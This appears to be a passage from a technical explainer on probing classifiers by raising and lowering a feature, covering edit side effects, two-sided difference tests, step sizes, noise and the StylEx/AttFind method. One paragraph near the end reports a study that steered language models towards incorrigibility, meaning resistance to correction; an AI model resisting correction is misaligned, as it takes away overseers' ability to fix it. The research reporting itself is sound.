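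A two-dimensional example shows what the adjustment does. Let the hair-length direction be $(1, 0)$ and the gender direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Under the linear models, moving one unit along the hair direction raises the hair score by 1 and the gender score by 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the gender direction leaves $(0.64, -0.48)$, which raises the hair score by 0.64 and doesn't change the gender score. However, to raise the hair score by a full unit, the corrected edit must move the latent variables 1.25 units from their starting point instead of 1.

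With the corrected directions, the hair edits no longer changed gender, but they still added beards because the correction relies on linear models that are only approximately right. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore had people rate the edited faces, collecting 40 ratings for each of 8,000 images. They treated these ratings as the truth even when they differed from what the generator was meant to produce, such as when raters saw a man in an image meant to show a woman. They discarded faces that looked fake or fell between categories, which left 5,713. They then estimated each attribute's effect on the classifiers' errors with a regression that included the other rated attributes, so that they could attribute the effect of an added beard to the beard rather than to longer hair.

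With these precautions, skin colour had a negligible effect in the experiment, while hair length, facial hair, makeup and age all mattered. Error rates on real portraits had suggested that the classifiers did worse on women with dark skin. The regression could not adjust for attributes that nobody had rated, such as earrings, which the edits tended to add when they turned dark-skinned men into women. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the ratings.

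Text-driven editing has the same problem. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) derive an edit direction from pairs of prompts that describe opposite ends of a scale. If the prompts pair "young woman" with "old man", the age edit also changes the person's gender. They reduce this effect by using balanced prompts, such as "young person" and "old person", and by averaging only over the words that express age.

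### Changes that belong to the edit

Some changes that accompany an edit are legitimate. For example, making a person look older should probably make their hair greyer. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) use a causal graph to decide which other attributes an edit should change. If youth affects grey hair in the graph, editing age also changes hair colour, but editing hair colour does not change age. The experimenter has to supply the graph, and the result depends on it. Greyer hair belongs in the edit if the question is how a model would treat the same person at 70, but it contaminates the result if the question is how an age classifier uses wrinkles.

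Dash and colleagues also account for an error that could easily be mistaken for a two-sided effect. Their method encodes a photograph as latent variables and then generates the edited image from them. Even with no edit, the regenerated image is not a perfect copy, so they compare each edited image with this unedited reconstruction rather than the original photograph.

For example, suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.95 to the photograph, 0.85 to the reconstruction, 0.90 to the image with the feature raised, and 0.80 to the image with the feature lowered. Both edits reduce the probability compared with the photograph. But raising the feature increases the probability compared with the reconstruction, and lowering it decreases the probability, so the apparent reversal came from the encoder.

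### Making sure that "more" means more

An edit may also fail to move its own attribute in one direction. Pixel values are a simple example. On a white background, brightening a dark object makes it disappear, although every pixel value has gone up. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, avoid this by defining "adding" through separate measurements. For each attribute, such as black hair or high cheekbones, they use a function $g_i$ that gives a higher value when more of the attribute is present. An edit counts as an addition only if it lowers none of these values. When searching for an edited image $x'$ of an original $x_0$, they penalise any losses:

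$$\gamma \sum_i \max\{g_i(x_0) - g_i(x'),\, 0\}$$

If the score for "smiling" rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the score for "glasses" drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the sum is 0.2, because only the drop counts. Other terms in the search favour few additions, a change in the predicted class, and a realistic image close to the original. For face photographs, the functions are classifiers trained to detect each attribute. For skin lesions, where no attribute labels were available, they are coordinates of an image generator, with the sign flipped if lowering the coordinate adds the attribute.

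This method lets an experimenter say which way an attribute moved, but it does not make the tested classifier monotonic in that attribute. Because the method uses a penalty, the search can still allow a small loss in one attribute if that helps enough elsewhere. The method also depends on accurate attribute functions. Balakrishnan and colleagues used human raters instead of a trained classifier because a classifier that confuses hair length with gender would introduce the same error into the edits.

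### Leaving the training data

A large edit can produce an input unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a ReLU network, a common type of network, usually approaches 1 as an input moves farther from that data. The units in a ReLU network output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the class whose logit has the highest slope ends up with almost all the probability.

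The theorem covers inputs scaled by an ever larger factor. It holds for almost every input, provided no two classes have identical slopes in any region. The same reasoning applies to most straight-line edits from any starting point, but it can fail for edits to a particular table column, for instance if the network's output does not depend on that column in the outermost region.

Two units are enough to produce a reversal. Take a two-class network with the logit

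$$z(a) = 2 - \max(0, a) + 3\max(0, a - 2)$$

and suppose that no training case has $a$ above 2. As $a$ rises from 0 to 2, the probability falls from 0.881 to 0.5. At $a = 4$ it is 0.982. The last term was zero for every training case, so the training data placed no limit on its weight of 3, and the rise reveals nothing that the network learned about the feature.

A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves differently because each of its logits is a sum of bumps centred on training examples. When an input is far from every training example, all the logits are close to zero, so the classes have nearly equal probabilities. A large enough edit in either direction would therefore push a typical ReLU network towards complete confidence and an RBF network towards equal class probabilities, whatever each had learned about the feature.

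The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, and it doesn't carry over to language models that rescale their activations. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on noise, including the most misleading nearby variants they could find. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated sets of photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

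### Finding a usable range of strengths

An image edit can damage the picture long before it reaches such extremes. If strong edits in both directions leave visible flaws, confidence may fall both ways even when the classifier does not use the attribute the edit is meant to change. If the edit is too weak, nothing visible changes.

Ekin and Gandelsman look for the range in between automatically. Their search estimates a maximum strength from the example prompts and doubles it for as long as the edited image stays reasonably similar to the original. It then generates images at several strengths and measures how different each one looks from the next. It adds an intermediate strength where the gap is too large, and elsewhere it shifts the strengths until the gaps are more even. Finally, it discards images that are too similar to the original or too different from it. The search needs about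 14 images on average and takes about 26 seconds.

The published procedure starts at zero and searches upwards, so a two-sided query would need a second search in the opposite direction. The two ranges may differ in length. The search also measures overall visual difference, so an age edit could pass even if it changed the person's gender.

Ekin and Gandelsman score how evenly their edits progress with a measure they call Monotonic Increment Deviation. For each step, it compares the step's share of the total change in the attribute with its share of the total visible change, and zero is the best score. Despite its name, the measure doesn't detect reversals, because it ignores the sign of each change. If the attribute rises by 0.2, rises by 0.2 again and then falls by 0.2, over three steps with equal visible change, the edit gets a perfect score.

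### Checking where a reversal came from

The simplest check is to look at the edited images. Penzel and Denzler count being able to do this as an advantage of editing inputs rather than a network's internals. Checking more than a few images requires measurements. The table shows what to expect when raising and lowering the feature both reduce a class's probability, or when a response curve reverses direction.

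| Cause | Edited attribute, measured separately | Attributes that should stay fixed | Smaller steps | Another editing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier learned a turning point at the original value | Changes steadily | Stay fixed | The reversal shrinks but remains | The reversal remains |
| The edit changes a second attribute | Usually changes steadily | At least one changes | The reversal may disappear | The reversal disappears if the new method lacks this side effect |
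| The input leaves the training data | Changes steadily | May all stay fixed | The reversal disappears | The reversal may remain if the new edits are just as extreme |
| The edit damages the image | Stalls or becomes hard to rate | Several may change, or the image looks fake | The reversal disappears | The reversal often moves or disappears |

Smaller steps make a real effect near a peak harder to detect, because the effect shrinks faster than the step. In the toy model with its peak at $x = 3$, a step of 1 in either direction lowers the probability by 0.150, but a step of 0.5 lowers it by only 0.029. Slight flaws in an edited image could easily hide a change that small. With a model built from decision trees, a small step may not cross any threshold, and then the output doesn't change. Testing a range of step sizes is therefore more informative than testing one very small step.

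Repeating the test with another editing method helps most when the two methods are likely to produce different errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that their generator may have linked long hair with beards because long-haired men in its training photographs often had them. A second generator trained on similar photographs could produce the same error, and the two sets of results would then agree because of it. Penzel and Denzler list two alternatives to generated edits, which are designing synthetic changes by hand and taking new photographs in which only the chosen property differs. Both take more work, but photographing the same man with longer hair would not add a beard.

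## What raising and lowering a feature can show

Suppose an experimenter has an edit that changes only the intended feature, so any reversal comes from the classifier. Write $f$ for the output, $x$ for the feature's original value and $s$ for the step size. A two-sided query takes three runs of the model and gives two changes in output:

$$d_+ = f(x+s) - f(x), \qquad d_- = f(x-s) - f(x)$$

The output can be a class probability, a difference of logits or confidence, provided it is the same in all three runs.

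### Directional and common parts

Half the difference between the two changes depends on which way the feature moved, and half their sum is common to both directions:

$$D = \frac{d_+ - d_-}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{d_+ + d_-}{2}$$

Raising the feature produces a change of $C + D$ and lowering it produces a change of $C - D$, where $C$ is the common part and $D$ is the directional part. In the toy model at $x = 2$, raising the feature by 1 changes the probability by +0.150 and lowering it by 1 changes the probability by −0.612, so the directional part is 0.381 and the common part is −0.231. The two changes have the same sign only when the common part is larger in absolute value than the directional part.

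If the curve is smooth and the step is small, a Taylor expansion relates the two parts to the curve's slope $f'$ and its curvature $f''$, the rate at which the slope changes:

$$D \approx s\,f'(x), \qquad C \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\,f''(x)$$

Halving the step halves the directional part but quarters the common part, so with a small enough step, raising and lowering the feature change the confidence in opposite directions wherever the slope isn't zero. If both changes are negative on a smooth curve, either the starting point is very close to a peak or the step is long enough to reach past one.

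The directional part equals $(f(x+s) - f(x-s))/2$, which doesn't include the original output. Dividing it by $s$ gives the central difference, a common estimate of the slope. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) lists it with the forward difference, which compares the original output with the output after raising the feature, and the backward difference, which compares the original output with the output after lowering it. At the toy model's peak, the central difference is zero at every step size, so reporting it alone wouldn't show that the output falls on both sides.

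An error that adds the same amount to both edited outputs changes only the common part. In the earlier example, the classifier's confidence was 0.95 for the photograph, 0.85 for the unedited reconstruction, and 0.90 and 0.80 for the edited images. The directional part is 0.05 with either the photograph or the reconstruction as the baseline, but the common part is −0.10 against the photograph and zero against the reconstruction.

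A nonzero common part doesn't prove a reversal. If a two-class model's logit is 2 and rises by 1 for each unit of the feature, raising the feature by one unit increases the probability by 0.072, and lowering it by one unit decreases the probability by 0.150. The common part is −0.039 in probability but zero in logits. With two classes, each change has the same sign in probability as in logits.

### What each pattern of signs proves

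On a monotonically rising curve, $f(x-s) \le f(x) \le f(x+s)$, so raising the feature can't reduce confidence and lowering it can't increase confidence. On a falling curve, both inequalities are reversed. So if raising and lowering the feature both increase confidence, or both reduce it, the curve isn't monotonic between $x-s$ and $x+s$. This is true of any model, smooth or not.

| Feature raised | Feature lowered | What this proves between $x-s$ and $x+s$ | What remains possible |
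|---|---|---|---|
| Output rises | Output falls | The curve is not monotonically falling | It rises throughout, or it reverses between the tested values |
| Output falls | Output rises | The curve is not monotonically rising | It falls throughout, or it reverses between the tested values |
| Output falls | Output falls | The curve is not monotonic, and if it is continuous it has a peak inside the range | The peak may be away from $x$, and there may be more reversals |
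| Output rises | Output rises | The curve is not monotonic, and if it is continuous it has a valley inside the range | The valley may be away from $x$, and there may be more reversals |
| No change on one side | A change on the other | The feature affects the output | The curve is flat on the unchanged side, or it leaves its starting value and returns |
| No change | No change | If the curve is monotonic, it is flat throughout | The output varies between or beyond the tested values |

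In real image classifiers, raising and lowering a feature can change confidence in the same direction. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) looked for faint patterns that move an image across the boundary of a class. They found images close to the boundary, measured how the boundary curved there, and averaged over many images to get the directions of strongest curvature. Adding one of these patterns to a photograph of a deer made a network predict "frog", and so did subtracting it. Other patterns pushed images out of the "frog" class whether they were added or subtracted. The class score was often roughly symmetrical about some point and monotonic on each side of it.

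An experimenter who only added the first pattern would conclude that more of it means "frog". Subtracting it shows that the size of the change matters much more than its sign. However, Jetley and colleagues chose these directions for their curvature, and the patterns have no clear visual meaning, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary attributes behave this way. The researchers expected the many directions without curvature to have a negligible effect on the predicted class.

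When raising and lowering a feature have opposite effects, the response can be monotonic but doesn't have to be. From $x = 2.4$ in the toy model, raising the feature by 1 adds 0.025 to the probability and lowering it by 1 removes 0.474, but the curve peaks at 3, between 2.4 and 3.4. To classify steering directions in language models, *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the direction and size of the effect, and separately requires an approximately monotonic response over a range of negative and positive strengths.

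The three outputs also determine a parabola. *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022) notes that the central difference is the slope of this parabola at $x$. The parabola turns at $x - sD/(2C)$. For $x = 2$ and a step of 1, this is 2.82, close to the true peak at 3. But the real curve rises from 1 to 3, so the parabola wrongly places a turn inside the tested range. The estimate is useful for choosing where to test next, and that test shows whether there is a reversal.

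Even two zeros don't prove that a feature has no influence. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a shop will be busy from the number of days since it opened, and has learned a weekly pattern:

$$f(x) = 0.5 + 0.3\sin(2\pi x/7)$$

Moving the date seven days forwards or backwards doesn't change the probability, whatever the starting day. Moving it two days from $x = 0$ changes the probability by +0.292 or −0.292, depending on the direction. Steps of 14 or 21 days would also have no effect, so testing more step sizes helps only if at least one isn't a multiple of seven days.

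### From one upward test to a general claim

One upward test is enough for a narrow claim, such as "raising this feature by 1 raises this input's score by 0.15". Scholbeck and colleagues prefer forward differences to slopes because a forward difference gives the exact change for its step. A slope describes a tangent, which may diverge from the curve well before the feature has moved a whole unit.

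People often conclude more than this from the same test, namely that the feature raises the score. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. The edit raised the feature and changed nothing else that affects the classifier.
2. The output rose by more than measurement noise.
3. Lowering the feature from the same starting point would reduce the output.
4. Steps of other sizes would have effects in the same directions.
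5. Other inputs would respond in the same way.

The upward test shows only that raising the feature increases the output. The downward test checks whether lowering the feature reduces the output, at one step size and for one input. If the output rises in both tests, the general claim that the output rises and falls with the feature is false for this input, and further upward tests can't change that. If the output falls in the downward test, the result is consistent with the claim, but other step sizes and inputs are still untested.

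The downward test can also reveal some faults in the edit. Damage that lowers the score by a similar amount in both directions produces a negative common part. But if an edit adds a beard whenever it lengthens hair and removes one whenever it shortens hair, adding and removing the beard can move the score in opposite directions, and the result looks like an effect of hair length alone.

*Machine Learning with the Sugeno Integral* (2020) describes a one-sided method for finding a feature's direction. The paper's classifier assumes every feature is either "the higher the better" or "the lower the better". If nobody knows which applies, the paper recommends fitting a flexible model, such as a neural network, raising the feature slightly in every training case, and counting how often the output rises and falls. The more frequent result decides the direction.

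If the toy model had 70 training cases at $x = 2$ and 30 at $x = 4$, this method would choose "the higher the better", although raising the feature lowers confidence in 30 of the cases. Testing small decreases as well wouldn't help, because at each of these inputs raising and lowering the feature have opposite effects. The 30 falls in confidence already show a problem, since a model whose confidence rises monotonically with the feature would produce none. It is therefore worth reporting both counts, not only the larger one.

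### How the answer depends on the step

The table gives the results of a two-sided query on the toy model's probability, always starting from $x = 2$.

| Step size | Feature raised | Feature lowered | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.036 | −0.043 | +0.039 | −0.004 |
| 1 | +0.150 | −0.612 | +0.381 | −0.231 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.730 | +0.365 | −0.365 |
| 3 | −0.612 | −0.731 | +0.060 | −0.671 |

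With a step of 1, raising the feature seems to increase the probability. With a step of 2, raising it seems to have no effect, because $x = 4$ is as far from the peak as $x = 2$. With a step of 3, raising and lowering the feature both reduce the probability. Each result is correct, but a report of it is incomplete without the step size. Another run at $x = 3$ would show that the step of 2 produces no net change because the probability rises and then falls.

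*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) shows that this dependence limits what any importance score can describe. It calls a score locally faithful if its sign matches the feature's effect within some neighbourhood of the input, and globally faithful if it matches over the whole range. One example is the two-class model $f(x) = \sigma(x^2)$, which might be used to detect measurements unusually far from normal. From $x = 0, moving either way raises the probability. From $x = -0.5$, raising the feature to 0 lowers the probability from 0.56 to 0.5, but raising it to 1 increases it to 0.73. No single sign matches both effects, so no score can be globally faithful to this model.

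The neighbourhood also shrinks as the input approaches the turning point. In this model, raising a negative $x$ lowers the probability only if the step is less than twice the distance to zero. That limit is 1 for an input at −0.5 and 0.02 for an input at −0.01. An experimenter who uses the same step for every input will therefore find that raising and lowering the feature have opposite effects on the probability for some inputs and both increase it for others, even though every input has the same curve.

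For a table column, a natural step is often one that people would understand, such as one year of age. Larger steps cover more of the curve but can leave the training data, and Scholbeck and colleagues warn that forward differences carry more of this risk than slopes. A long step also doesn't show the shape of the curve between its ends. *fmeffects* (2023), a software package for computing forward differences, therefore reports a non-linearity measure, which compares the curve along the step with a straight line between the end points. A value of 1 means the line fits perfectly, and a negative value means it predicts the curve worse than the curve's average does.

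For the toy model's step from 2 to 4, the measure is about −6 because the straight line is flat at 0.731, while the curve rises to 0.881 in the middle. Computing the measure takes extra model runs along the step. A low value also doesn't prove a reversal, since a monotonic curve can be far from straight.

Some experiments measure the response before choosing the step. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) measures how well steering works at regular intervals of strength from −2 to 2, then uses the largest strength within the region where performance keeps rising. This gives a strong effect without passing a peak. But because this method chooses the step to avoid reversals, a later test at that strength does not show that the whole response is monotonic.

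### Unequal room

A feature near one end of its scale may have little room on that side. A test mark of 95 out of 100 can fall by 20 but rise by only 5. The sign patterns still work if the experimenter raises the feature by $h$ and lowers it by a different amount $k$, and they then apply to the range from $x - k$ to $x + h$. The formulas for the two parts need correcting, however. Fitting a parabola through the three points gives

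$$f'(x) \approx \frac{k^2 d_+ - h^2 d_-}{hk(h+k)}, \qquad f''(x) \approx \frac{2(k d_+ + h d_-)}{hk(h+k)}$$

Suppose the output rises by 0.01 for each additional mark. Raising the mark by 5 adds 0.05, and lowering it by 20 removes 0.20. Half the sum of these changes is −0.075, which looks like a common effect even though the curve is a straight line. The corrected formula gives a curvature of zero.

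Raising a feature can also have little effect because the output is already high. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* found that steering language models towards incorrigibility, meaning resistance to correction, had a strong effect, while steering them towards corrigibility had a smaller one. The paper attributes this to the models' high corrigibility before steering. A small upward change may therefore reflect a ceiling rather than a weak influence. Measuring a difference of logits removes the ceiling that probabilities impose.

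### Noise and cost

A classifier usually gives the same output each time it receives the same input, but edits made with an image generator or sampled text can vary. If each output can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the difference between two outputs can be wrong by up to $2\varepsilon$. The sign of a change smaller than $2\varepsilon$ is unreliable, so the experimenter should treat the change as zero.

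Near a peak, this sets a minimum step. The slope there is zero and the drop on each side is about $s^2|f''|/2$, so the drop exceeds $2\varepsilon$ only if

$$s > 2\sqrt{\varepsilon/|f''(x)|}$$

The curvature at the toy model's peak is −0.21, so if outputs are accurate to 0.01, the step must be at least about 0.44. With a smaller step, the measurements could show no change in either direction, or even a rise, although both true changes are negative.

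Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, work out the same compromise for estimates of the slope. For a single feature, their limits on the error are

$$\text{one-sided: } \frac{Ls}{2} + \frac{2\varepsilon}{s}, \qquad \text{two-sided: } \frac{Ms^2}{6} + \frac{\varepsilon}{s}$$

where $L$ is the largest possible curvature and $M$ is the fastest rate at which the curvature can change. The first term in each limit grows with the step because the curve bends, and the second shrinks because a longer step makes the noise matter less. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and both $L$ and $M$ equal to 1, the steps that Berahas and colleagues recommend are 0.063 for the one-sided estimate and 0.18 for the two-sided one. The errors are then at most 0.063 and 0.011.

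This accuracy requires more runs. Raising each of $K$ features takes $K + 1$ runs, one for the original input and one for each feature. Raising and lowering each feature takes $2K + 1$, so 20 features need 41 runs instead of 21. AttFind, the search procedure in StylEx, tests both directions, while Morris's method, a screening technique for many inputs, uses one-sided steps.

Whether the extra runs are worthwhile depends on the purpose. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) compared one-sided and two-sided slopes inside an algorithm that searches for a function's lowest value. The two-sided version took significantly more runs, and on most problems its solutions were not much more accurate. A rough slope can be good enough for an optimizer because it measures a new one after each move. But in a test for reversals,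 only the downward run shows what happens below the feature's original value.

Raising every feature and then lowering only those that had an effect would miss features that affect the classifier's confidence only when lowered. In the toy model at $x = 2$ with a step of 2, for example, raising the feature changes nothing, but lowering it removes almost all of the probability.

### When two predictions settle everything

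If a classifier is known to be monotonic, running it at the two ends of a range can show that its prediction is the same throughout. Marques-Silva and colleagues use this to find a minimal set of features that guarantees a prediction. As long as those features keep their values, the predicted class stays the same whatever happens to the others, and no feature can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee. The method requires that the classes be ordered and that raising a feature never lower the predicted class.

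The algorithm keeps two copies of the input, a lower and an upper one. It takes one feature at a time, setting it to its lowest possible value in the lower copy and its highest in the upper copy. If the classifier gives both copies the same class, the feature stays free. If the classes differ, the algorithm restores the feature's actual value in both copies and adds it to the sufficient set.

The student from the earlier example earned an A with 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in homework and no optional project. A score of at least 5 but below 7 earns a C, and a score of at least 2 but below 4 earns an E.

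| Feature tested | Lower copy (quiz, exam, homework, project) | Grade | Upper copy | Grade | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 0, 10, 5, 0 | C | 10, 10, 5, 0 | A | Keep fixed |
| Exam | 10, 0, 5, 0 | E | 10, 10, 5, 0 | A | Keep fixed |
| Homework | 10, 10, 0, 0 | A | 10, 10, 10, 0 | A | Leave free |
| Project | 10, 10, 0, 0 | A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | A | Leave free |

The quiz and exam marks together guarantee the A. The last pair of runs covers every combination of homework and project marks (121 of them, counting only whole marks), because each combination lies between the two copies. No combination can get a lower grade than the lower copy or a higher grade than the upper copy, and both copies get an A.

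Suppose the classifier subtracts one point from the weighted score of quiz, exam and homework whenever the homework mark is between 2 and 3. None of the eight runs used such a mark, so the algorithm would produce the same table and again label homework irrelevant. But a student with 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 2 in homework and no project would score 8.2 and lose the A, so a single reversal between the limits is enough to break the guarantee.

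Marques-Silva and colleagues give a companion algorithm that finds features whose change can alter the prediction. It starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time for as long as the two copies still receive different classes. For this student, it ends with only the exam mark free. This result doesn't depend on monotonicity in the same way, because if the final copies receive different grades, at least one of those grades differs from the student's own. A reversal could still make the algorithm overlook a smaller set and return more features than necessary.

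Assuming monotonicity saves a lot of computation. On a set of bankruptcy cases, the first algorithm needed 24 classifier runs on average, against 1,217 for Anchor, a widely used method that does not make this assumption. For 64.1% of the cases, Anchor's explanation also failed for at least one possible input. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls monotonicity the most important assumption that makes logical explanations of this kind computable.

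Testing can't fully establish that a classifier is monotonic. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) approximates the model with a decision tree, then uses a solver to search the tree for violations to test on the model. Even if the solver finds none, the model may not be monotonic, because that result only proves that the tree is.

### Centre points in experiments

Statisticians face the same problem when they plan physical experiments. A two-level experiment runs a process with each factor, such as speed or temperature, at a low and a high setting. SAS's *Example 7.3 Factorial Design with Center Points* explains that such designs assume the response is close to linear between the settings. Experimenters check this by adding runs at the centre, where every factor is halfway between its two settings.

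The test for curvature compares the average result at the low and high settings with the average at the centre. With one factor, the first average minus the second is the common part of a two-sided query. If a process yields 60 at the low setting, 62 at the high setting and 75 at the centre, the common part is 61 − 75 = −14. Comparing only the low and high settings would suggest that the factor hardly matters.

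Physical measurements vary, so experimenters repeat the centre run. *Adding centerpoints*, a section of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, suggests spreading three to five centre runs through the experiment, which also shows whether the process drifts over time. The statistics program JMP estimates the noise from these repeats alone, because the factors also affect how results differ at the other settings.

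Centre points add few runs to a two-level experiment. With five factors, every combination of two levels takes 32 runs, and three to five centre runs bring the total to 35 to 37. Every combination of three levels takes 243. But because all the factors move to the centre together, an experimenter can't tell which of them caused a difference, and a peak in one factor can cancel a valley in another. Finding the source requires at least three levels of each factor, according to JMP's documentation. A two-sided query on each feature provides those levels in $2K + 1$ runs for $K$ features, or 11 runs for five. Because each query holds the other features fixed, it can't show whether a reversal appears only when two features change together.

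## How StylEx tests image attributes in both directions

StylEx is the clearest published use of the two-sided query on image classifiers. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues developed it at Google and described it in *Explaining in Style* (2021). It searches for visual attributes that affect a classifier's decision, such as whether a cat's mouth is open or how thick a person's eyebrows are. Its search procedure, AttFind, raises and lowers every coordinate of an image generator. AttFind discards a coordinate if raising it and lowering it both increase the target class's score on average. Later methods built on StylEx, including two that are both named DiffEx.

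### Training the generator with the classifier

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, which makes an image from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate often changes one recognisable attribute and little else. But an ordinary generator is trained only to make realistic images, so it can leave out details that matter to a classifier. When Lang and colleagues trained a generator on retina photographs without using the classifier, all the retinas it produced looked healthy, so they could not use it to show what a disease classifier responds to.

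StylEx therefore uses the classifier during training. An encoder converts a photograph into a list of numbers, and the generator tries to reproduce the photograph from those numbers and the classifier's output. The training loss favours realistic copies that resemble the original. It also includes a penalty that grows if the classifier responds differently to the copy $x'$ than to the original $x$:

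$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\left[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\right]$$

Here $C$ gives the class probabilities, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. If the classifier gives a leaf a probability of 0.9 for "sick" and its copy 0.6, the penalty is 0.311.

This penalty should also make two-sided tests more reliable, because an imperfect copy can shift both edited outputs in the same direction and create an apparent reversal, as in the earlier reconstruction example.

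### AttFind step by step

The user chooses a target class $y$, such as "dog", and a set of images that the classifier assigns to some other class. AttFind then works as follows:

1. In every image, shift each style coordinate $s$ in direction $d = +1$ and again in direction $d = -1$. Record the change in the target class's logit, $\Delta[x, s, d] = C_y(\tilde{x}) - C_y(x)$, where $C_y$ now stands for that logit and $\tilde{x}$ is the edited image.
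2. Average the changes over all the images, separately for each coordinate and direction.
3. If a coordinate's two averages are both positive, set both to zero.
4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
5. Remove every image in which the selected change raised the logit by more than a threshold $t$. The selected attribute is enough to explain these images.
6. Repeat with the remaining images and coordinates until no images are left or the search has found the desired number of attributes.

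Lang and colleagues explain in a footnote that the third step discards any coordinate with an "inconsistent change direction". They use logits, which still respond when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but with several classes a higher logit for $y$ doesn't guarantee a higher probability.

The table shows an invented search for "dog" attributes in three photographs of cats, with a threshold of 1.5.

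| Attribute | Direction | Image A | Image B | Image C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth opening | Raised | +2.0 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Mouth opening | Lowered | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Ear pointedness | Raised | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Ear pointedness | Lowered | +0.2 | +1.8 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Fur brightness | Raised | +1.5 | +0.9 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Fur brightness | Lowered | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

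Brightening the fur raises the "dog" logit most on average, but darkening it also raises the logit, so AttFind sets both averages to zero. It selects "open the mouth" and removes image A, where the logit rose by 2.0. Over images B and C, making the ears less pointed now raises the logit by 0.95 on average, while brightening and darkening the fur both still raise it. AttFind selects "less pointed ears" next and removes image B.

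The classifier initially labels all three photographs "cat". If it has only two classes and the logit measures "dog" against "cat", raising the logit makes the classifier less confident in "cat", at least until the prediction changes. Brightening and darkening the fur both raise the logit, so in this case both reduce the classifier's confidence. In a two-class model, AttFind discards the coordinates that, on average, reduce confidence when moved in either direction.

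For $K$ coordinates, the search needs $2K$ edited versions of each image. Removing an image doesn't alter the changes recorded for the others, so a program can store every change and recalculate only the averages.

### How often the selected attributes change a decision

Lang and colleagues tested whether changing up to ten of the selected attributes could change a classifier's decision. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 randomly chosen images for which the decision changed.

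| Classifier | Coordinates chosen by comparing labelled images | AttFind with a standard generator | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Perceived age | 16.9 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Healthy and sick plants | 14.6 | 58.2 | 91.2 |
| Perceived gender | 14.3 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8 | 18.9 | 66.7 |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0 | 15.7 | 25.0 |

The first column of results comes from an earlier method by Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman. It compares images with different labels and selects the coordinates whose values differ most, without intervening on any of them. The second column also uses a standard generator but selects the coordinates with AttFind. For perceived gender, the success rate rises from 14.3% to 82.7%. This is good evidence for choosing coordinates by intervention if the aim is to change a classifier's output. The comparison favours AttFind, though,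 because AttFind selects coordinates for their effect on the classifier, which is what the test measures, and Wu's method was not designed to explain classifiers.

The last two columns both use AttFind, so comparing them shows the effect of including the classifier in the generator's training. The effect is small for faces but large for plants and retinas, where the classes differ in small details. Ten attributes are usually too few to change the decision for cats and dogs, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the large visual differences between the species. They needed 40 attributes to change the decision for 94% of the images.

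None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the discard rule. That would take two AttFind searches on the same generator, one with the rule and one without. Neither *Explaining in Style* nor its online supplement reports such a test. The success rates therefore don't show how many coordinates the rule removes or whether removing them improves the explanations.

The published pictures also don't show whether raising and lowering an attribute have opposite effects on the same image. To illustrate an attribute, Lang and colleagues show one image from each class, with the attribute raised in one and lowered in the other. For example, closing a dog's mouth in one picture and opening a cat's mouth in another doesn't show how both changes would affect the classifier's confidence for the same cat.

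### What people saw in the edits

In a user study, people watched two animations of the same attribute changing and then chose which of two further animations showed that attribute. Random guessing would be right half the time. For cats and dogs, people were right 93.3% of the time with StylEx's attributes and 65% with those from Wu's method. For perceived gender, the figures were 96% and 78.3%, and for perceived age, 98.3% and 85%. For plants, they were almost the same, at 91.6% and 91%.

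A second group described the most prominent change in one to four words. Their descriptions shared a word for all but one of StylEx's coordinates, but for fewer than half of those from Wu's method.

These results show that people can recognise the attributes, but not that they can tell which way an attribute changed. The supplement quotes six descriptions of one animation for the perceived-age classifier. All six mention "glasses", but two people said the glasses became larger, one said they became smaller and another said they became narrow. Descriptions of eyebrows also include both "thicker" and "thinner". The study counted shared words, so people who described opposite changes still counted as agreeing. The looping animation probably contributes to these opposite descriptions, because it plays each change forwards and backwards.

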